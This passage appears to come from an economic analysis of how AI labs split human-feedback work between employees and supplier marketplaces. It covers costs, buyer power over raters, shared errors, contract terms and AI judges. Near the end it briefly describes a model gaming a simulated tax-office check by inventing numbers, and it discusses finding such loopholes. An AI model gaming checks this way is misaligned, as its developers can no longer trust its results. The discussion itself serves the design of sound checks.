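Competition authorities don't appear to have challenged any investment in a feedback supplier. They might once have been quicker to act. Choi and Yi note that under its 1968 guidelines, the US Justice Department would challenge a merger between a supplier with 10% of sales in its market and a customer that made 6% of the purchases. By 1984 it had become much more tolerant. An authority can also allow a merger on conditions. When a door manufacturer bought its supplier Masonite in 2001, the Justice Department made it sell a factory to a new competitor. A marketplace's contractors can't be sold like a factory, but an authority could forbid exclusive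 contracts so that the specialists remained free to work for other labs.

### Computing power is the bigger obstacle

For a start-up that wants to train a frontier model, paying for computing power is a much larger problem than paying for feedback. Reflection AI agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of that year. By October, its estimated revenue had risen to $250 million a month, but that came from many companies.

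Suppose a lab with Reflection's computing bill buys 100,000 hours of specialists' time a year at $149 an hour, the price in the earlier example with a 33% margin. It would spend about $15 million a year on feedback and $1.8 billion on computing. Doubling the price of feedback would add less than 1% to the combined bill. If the lab bought a million hours, doubling the price would add only about 8%.

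Computing power is also harder to replace. A marketplace can recruit another thousand lawyers in weeks, while a large data centre usually takes years to plan and build. Some owners of computing power compete with their customers. SpaceX owns xAI, yet it rents computing power to Reflection and has made deals with Google and Anthropic. It could have refused, to try to hold these rivals back, but it would have given up billions of dollars in revenue. A lab that owned a feedback supplier would have the same financial reason to sell to its rivals, though for smaller sums.

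Feedback matters more to companies that start from someone else's open model. Foody writes that they can adapt one with a fraction of the resources a frontier lab needs. If such a company spends $5 million on computing and $5 million on feedback, doubling the price of feedback raises its total costs by half. These companies would probably lose the most if shared suppliers disappeared.

A short interruption can also do more harm than the cost suggests. *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018) describes how a company might refuse to supply an efficient rival, losing money now, to deprive the rival of profits it needs to succeed. Suppose a start-up has to show investors a better model by June. Losing its medical raters in April could cost it the next round of funding, even if it could replace them by July.

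### When a few buyers have the power

Large labs can also put pressure on suppliers they don't own. Sacra argues in *AI labs internalizing human data* that the largest labs can afford to build their own pools of raters or buy a supplier. Independent marketplaces might then get only extra work at busy times, requests for unusual specialists, and independent checks. Sacra adds that frontier labs usually use both internal and outside raters already.

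A lab can benefit from this threat without carrying it out. Suppose it accounts for a quarter of a supplier's revenue and demands a 10% discount. If the supplier pays a specialist $100 an hour, the discount lowers the price it charges the lab for that hour from $149 to $134. The supplier would still earn $34 on the hour, and nothing if the lab left, so it will probably agree. To get back to a 33% margin, it would then have to cut the specialist's pay to about $90.

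She could try another marketplace, but it may well sell to the same labs. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of Surge's growth to about 12 frontier labs, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three of which also buy from Mercor. A specialist choosing between six marketplaces therefore has fewer real alternatives than it seems. She can still refuse if she has good work elsewhere, as many doctors and lawyers do. Katya had no such work. After her first project ended without warning, Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

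Employment would not necessarily give workers more bargaining power. If four labs hired all their raters directly, a rater would have four possible employers, and switching between them might take longer than switching marketplaces. She would gain legal rights, including the right to organise, but the same number of companies would ultimately want her work.

Suppliers would be less vulnerable to losing a lab if they had other kinds of customers. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and its fundraising documents list financial companies such as Citi and Ramp as customers, according to 茄子. If that forecast is right, a single lab's threat to leave will matter less, and small labs' supply will be safer because the network will depend less on what the largest labs decide to do in house.

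### When models learn from the same people

Shared suppliers make it easier for new labs to compete, but they could also make the labs' models more alike. A customer who doesn't trust one chatbot's medical advice might ask another, without knowing that the same doctors helped train both.

For ordinary tasks, two labs would share few raters. If each picks 200 at random from a pool of 30,000, they will have only one or two in common on average. The overlap is much larger in a small field. If there are 40 suitable specialists and each lab uses 20 of them, about 10 will work for both.

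A supplier's habits may matter more than its individual raters, because the supplier screens and trains the raters and sometimes helps write their instructions. In Kohlenberg and colleagues' study of product reviews, two suppliers labelled the same texts differently, so the choice of supplier can affect the data. The InstructGPT raters, by contrast, were fairly interchangeable when they followed the same instructions. Two labs that use the same supplier but write their own detailed guidelines may therefore end up with quite different models.

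Shared mistakes are a bigger worry than shared taste. Suppose three labs each have a 10% chance of training a model that overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three models overlook it is 0.1%. If all three labs use rubrics based on the same faulty template from a shared supplier, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Nobody appears to have measured how much shared suppliers contribute to similarity between models. Their effect would be hard to separate from other causes, since labs also train on much of the same internet text and want to please many of the same customers. A researcher could start by having two groups of raters from each supplier compare the same answers under the same instructions. If groups from the same supplier agreed with each other more than with groups from other suppliers, the supplier would be influencing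 their ratings.

Bringing the work in house would make models more varied only if labs hired different kinds of people or trained them differently. Employees recruited from the same marketplace might bring the same habits. A lab could reduce the risk of shared mistakes more cheaply by testing its model with raters from a supplier that had no part in training it.

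## Dividing the work between employees and suppliers

When a company both makes and buys the same thing, economists call it plural sourcing. A lab does this if it trains its model with raters it employs and tests the model with a supplier's raters. This approach is worth considering for most feedback work, because the lab can use each group of raters to judge the other.

### Why firms make and buy the same thing

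*Surveying the Economics of Plural Modes of Organization* (Raynaud, Schnaider and Saes, 2019) credits Bradach and Eccles with defining the practice in 1989, when they described firms that ran different systems of control for the same function at the same time. Most franchise chains, for example, own some outlets and franchise the rest.

Williamson's theory does not easily explain this, because it implies that each kind of work has one best arrangement. If a supplier is cheaper for the first hour of grading, it should also be cheaper for the thousandth. Williamson suspected that firms that seemed to use both employees and suppliers for the same work were really handling two kinds of work, and sometimes they are. Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya, in *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?*, give the example of trucking companies that use their own drivers for trips that start and end at company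 depots and outside drivers for other trips of similar length.

Patent filing is a better test, because the process is highly standardised. *How Do Plural-Sourcing Firms Make and Buy?* (Sako, Chondrakis and Vaaler, 2016) covers 298,332 patent applications by 131 large companies. On average, the companies' own lawyers filed 36% of them. Eleven companies used outside lawyers for everything, and none filed all its own applications throughout the period.

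Firms seem to keep using both employees and suppliers even after they have had time to work out which is better. According to Raynaud and colleagues, American franchise chains kept opening both company-owned and franchised outlets as they expanded, and the share they owned stayed about the same.

One reason to use both employees and suppliers is that a lab can learn from its own team what the work should cost. Suppose a supplier bills ten hours for a legal rubric. If the lab's own lawyer needs six hours for a similar one, the lab can question the bill. If she needs fourteen, the supplier's lawyers may be rushing. Having an in-house team also makes it more believable that the lab could manage without the supplier. Some manufacturers keep their own salespeople in territories where they also use independent representatives, partly for these reasons.

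Suppliers put pressure on the in-house team too. Puranam and colleagues describe how company-owned and franchised restaurants compare themselves with each other, so each keeps raising the standard for the other. An in-house team with no supplier to compare itself with may not know that it is slow.

There is less evidence on results. Tiwana and Kim (2016), in *Concurrent IT Sourcing*, used survey data from 233 firms and found that doing the same computing work in house and through a supplier improved both parts, but only when the supplier's abilities complemented the firm's. A lab might therefore gain little from employing lawyers who know exactly what a marketplace's lawyers know, and more if its own lawyers understood the model and the marketplace's were still practising. Heide, Kumar and Wathne (2014), in *Concurrent sourcing, governance mechanisms, and performance outcomes in industrial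 value chains*, studied clothing manufacturers and also found that results depended on how a firm combined its controls on suppliers with its own production.

Researchers disagree about when firms choose to both make an input and buy it from a supplier. Parmigiani (2007), in *Why do firms both make and buy?*, surveyed small manufacturers and concluded that doing both is a distinct choice, not a halfway point between making and buying. Some studies find that firms do both when a supplier's work is hard to judge, but Parmigiani's does not, according to Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt (2010). Their paper, *A Concurrent Reconceptualization of Concurrent Sourcing*, suggests that the results conflict partly because researchers mean different things by "the same" input, and that two sources are easier to compare when their inputs are more alike. A lab should therefore give its employees and its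 supplier some of the same tasks, chosen at random, so that neither gets most of the hard cases.

The type of supplier can also matter. *Concurrent sourcing in the public sector* (2014) reports that local governments more often kept part of a service in house when the contractor was a for-profit company, and more often handed over the whole service when it was another government.

### How much to keep in house

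Using both employees and suppliers doesn't mean splitting the work evenly between them. In Puranam and colleagues' model, a firm weighs the basic cost difference between making and buying against the benefit that each brings to the other.

Suppose an in-house hour costs a lab $20 more than a bought one, before counting these benefits. If the lab does a share x of the work itself, better bargaining and checking save it $30x on each bought hour, and competition from the supplier saves it $10(1 − x) on each in-house hour. The average hour then costs 20x − 40x(1 − x) dollars more than if the lab bought everything.

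| Share done in house | Change in the cost of an average hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 10% | $1.60 cheaper |
| 25% | $2.50 cheaper |
| 50% | None |
| 100% | $20 dearer |

In Puranam and colleagues' model, the lab saves the most by doing 25% of the work in house, but it gets almost two-thirds of that saving from the first 10%. If the benefits of using both employees and suppliers were half as large, the lab should buy all of the work from suppliers. The model has not been tested on data by Puranam and colleagues, and the benefits would be hard for a lab to measure. A lab can still start with a small team and see whether its supplier's prices or error rates improve.

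The right share of work to keep in house also depends on how a firm manages its suppliers. Sako and colleagues found that companies did less patent work themselves when they used fewer law firms, kept them longer or chose ones with broader skills. But companies that both used few law firms and kept them for years tended to do more of the work themselves, apparently to guard against relying on them too much.

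### A decision for each job

The table brings together the tests from the earlier sections. Its ratings are judgments, which a lab should replace with its own figures where it has them.

| Job | Lab-specific knowledge | Ease of checking | Steadiness of demand | Sensitivity | Need for varied or independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing everyday answers in forty languages | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Low | Very high |
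| Writing demonstrations | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Grading medical answers | Low to medium | Medium | High overall, low in each specialty | Medium | High |
| Reviewing users' conversations | Low to medium | Medium to high | High | High | Medium |
| Writing rubrics for law or finance | Medium | Low | Low | Medium to high | Medium |
| Red-teaming unreleased models | Medium to high | Medium | Low, with peaks before releases | Very high | High |
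| Writing and auditing rubrics for dangerous topics | High | Low | High, for a small team | Very high | Medium |
| Auditing raters | High | Low | High | High | Low |

A lab has more reason to use employees when the work requires a lot of lab-specific knowledge, is hard to check, is steady or is sensitive. It has more reason to use suppliers when it needs varied or independent raters. Combining these factors into a single score would be misleading, because some of them can rule out an option regardless of the others. For example, a lab's employees can't represent the public, however well the lab manages them.

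On these ratings, a lab should:

- employ its auditors and the core team that writes rubrics for dangerous topics;
- employ a few editors for legal and financial rubrics, and buy the first drafts from practising specialists;
- employ red-teamers who know the model's past weaknesses, and bring in outsiders who don't, since they may try something different;
- employ a small team to review conversations in its main languages, and use contractors inside its own software for the others;
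- buy demonstrations and everyday comparisons, apart from a small sample that its own staff do as a yardstick.

Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure* describes a similar division at labs, with internal teams doing repetitive, constant work and suppliers giving second opinions. However, it draws on an interview with an executive of Prolific, which is itself a supplier.

#### Rubrics for dangerous topics

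A rubric for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon has to list the details that would make an answer useful. If that list leaked, it might help a criminal, and it could stay dangerous for decades.

Suppose a lab needs 300 of these rubrics a year. If each takes one person 20 hours to write and a second person 10 hours to audit, that is 9,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. The demand is steady enough to hire employees for, but five people can't be expert in every relevant branch of biology, chemistry and computer security. The lab can contract directly with named specialists in the fields they don't cover. It can often ask these specialists a narrow question, such as whether a particular error would make a procedure fail, without showing them the whole rubric or the model.

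The five employees may also develop the same blind spots. An outside group, such as the assessors OpenAI has let in, could write its own criteria for a few topics before seeing the lab's. Any criterion that only the outside group included is worth investigating.

#### Medical answers

Suppose a lab needs doctors to grade 2,000 medical answers a week, at 15 minutes each. That is 500 hours of grading, or full-time work for about a dozen people. But if the answers are spread evenly over 25 specialties, each specialty needs only 20 hours a week. The lab would be paying a full-time cardiologist for twice the hours it needs. She would also have to leave the clinic, where she keeps her knowledge current.

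The lab should buy most of the grading from practising doctors and employ perhaps three of its own. The employed doctors would write the guidelines, study disagreements and grade a random 5% of the answers without seeing the contractors' scores. This sample would take them about 25 hours a week. If they regularly need 25 minutes for an answer, the lab is giving contractors too little time.

When two doctors give different scores, doctors employed by the developer should correct plain errors, such as a missed drug interaction, and keep both scores when both are defensible.

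#### Everyday answers in forty languages

Here the lab mostly needs many different people. To estimate, within five percentage points, the share of a language's speakers who prefer one style of answer, it needs a random sample of about 385 speakers. For forty languages, it needs about 15,400 people, most of whom would have only a few hours' work.

A supplier can find raters who speak different languages much more easily than a lab can. Prolific has about 200,000 active participants who speak more than 80 languages in total, according to Sacra. But they live in only about 40 countries, and a Swahili speaker in London may not want the same answer as one in Mombasa. The lab should therefore specify where raters live as well as which languages they speak.

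The developer should also employ or retain someone for each of its largest languages who knows the language well enough to write the known-answer items. Translating the items from English can make their known answers wrong. For example, one answer in an English pair might be clearly more polite, but both could be rude in Korean if the translator chose the wrong level of formality.

### What to put in the contract

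For the work it buys, a lab should agree at least these terms:

- The lab pays by the hour for work that is hard to check, such as writing rubrics, and bases the time allowance on how long its own staff take. It pays by the task only when it can easily tell good work from bad, as with maths answers.
- Each specialist gets a minimum amount of paid work, for example 80 hours, unless the lab catches her cheating. The supplier has to pass this guarantee on to her.
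- The lab picks a random audit sample after the supplier delivers the work. Its own staff write the hidden known-answer items, and the supplier doesn't know which ones they are.
- The supplier records who made each judgment, using a code instead of a name. It also records her country, the tests she passed, her pay, how long she had worked that day, and which version of the guidelines she saw.
- Raters can send objections straight to the lab's staff. The clock stops while they write, and the lab replies within two working days.

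The guarantee would make it more expensive to cancel a project suddenly. If a lab cancelled after two days, it would owe a specialist on $100 an hour another $6,400 for the remaining 64 hours. This would give the lab a good reason to test its instructions on five people before it recruits 200.

Disclosure would also make the data more useful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice. Researchers usually treat disagreement as random noise around a stable preference, but a rater's choices may also depend on her state when she made them. If a lab knows how long she had been working, it can check whether her choices change late in the day. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which most of the major RLHF papers did not report how often raters agreed.

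A lab that recruits its own contractors can set these terms without negotiating with a supplier. Sacra's *Surge AI Enables Internal Recruitment* describes software that lets labs send tasks to people they recruit themselves. The lab then has to test, monitor and replace those people, which Sacra considers the hardest part to copy quickly.

### When AI does the judging

AI feedback replaces a person's choice between two answers with a model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback for summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. A 2025 textbook with the same title advises most people who train models on preferences to start with AI-generated preferences.

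For some models, nobody judges the individual pairs. According to the textbook, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the "preferred" answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "rejected" ones from a model with 0.6 billion, relying on the larger model to give better answers.

AI judges have biases of their own. GPT-4, for example, tended to prefer longer answers and answers that resembled its own. A lab that trains on such preferences can end up with a long-winded model, so people still have to check the judge's choices.

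Several methods use people only where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with a language model's labels and adds human labels for selected cases. On two public preference datasets, it matched the quality of fully human labelling with less than half the human work.

*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the costs of a similar system. In one task, AI models first labelled posts about disasters by the kind of humanitarian information they contained. People then labelled three batches of the posts whose labels were most doubtful, each 5% of the total.

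| | AI rounds | Human rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4.33 | $8.10 |
| Improvement in accuracy after the first round | 3.9 points | 8.5 points |

Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 89.4%. People labelled 15% of the posts but accounted for two-thirds of both the cost and the improvement. Newer models have long surpassed the one used, GPT-4o mini, so AI could probably handle more of the posts today. The task also had correct answers, which many preference judgments lack.

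AI feedback mostly replaces the work that labs have the best reasons to buy from suppliers. Suppose a lab uses the equivalent of 1,000 full-time raters, 50 of them employees and the rest contractors. AI then takes over the work of 800 contractors, and the lab hires ten more employees to check the AI's judgments. Employees now make up 29% of the human workforce, up from 5%, although the lab has brought almost no work in house. If the lab had employed all 1,000 raters, it would now have to dismiss most of them.

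Automatic checks and simulated task environments can replace repeated grading with work done once to build them. If specialists and programmers spent 400 hours at $150 an hour building a simulated tax office, and a model attempted its tasks 100,000 times, the environment would cost 60 cents per attempt. At the same hourly rate, a person who spent 15 minutes grading each attempt would cost $37.50 per attempt. The lab would replace 25,000 hours of grading with 400 hours of building. Labs haven't published real figures for this, and the saving would be much smaller for an environment used only a few times.

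A mistake in the environment also affects all 100,000 attempts. If the program checks only that the tax form is complete, the model may learn to fill it with invented numbers. Somebody has to look for such loopholes before training and read a sample of the model's attempts afterwards. Forty hours of this work would add only 10% to the cost of the environment.

A lab can pay suppliers to build environments, since demand comes in bursts and people outside the lab often know the work best, as accountants know how a tax office runs. It should employ the people who look for loopholes in those environments, because they need to know how its models have cheated before. They should not check environments they built themselves, because they may overlook their own assumptions.

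### Signs that the split is wrong

Idle employees are the most obvious sign that a lab has hired too many people, but managers can hide the problem by giving them easier work. A lawyer paid $100 an hour who spends quiet weeks comparing chatbot replies looks busy, yet the lab could buy those comparisons from someone who charges $25. The lab should therefore track how much of each employee's time goes to the work they were hired for. If that share stays low for several months, it should stop replacing people who leave.

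A rising error rate on the hidden known-answer items suggests that a supplier's work is getting worse. A lab shouldn't react to a single bad week, though, because with only 200 of these items, a rise in errors from 10% to 15% could easily be chance. The same rise over a month, with 800 items, almost certainly isn't chance unless a few raters made most of the errors.

The lab should then give the same items to its own staff. If the staff still answer correctly, the supplier may have replaced experienced raters with beginners or cut the time for each task. If the staff also answer incorrectly, the guidelines have probably become unclear or the "known" answers are out of date, and changing supplier would not fix either problem.

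Labs can find it hard to notice when a supplier understands the rubrics better than they do. Sako and colleagues argue that companies that rely on the same few suppliers for years can lose the ability to understand what they buy. A lab can test for this every few months by asking its staff to revise a rubric without the supplier's help and explain why each criterion is worth its points. If they have to ask the supplier, the lab should have them resume writing some of the rubrics, even if they are slower at first.
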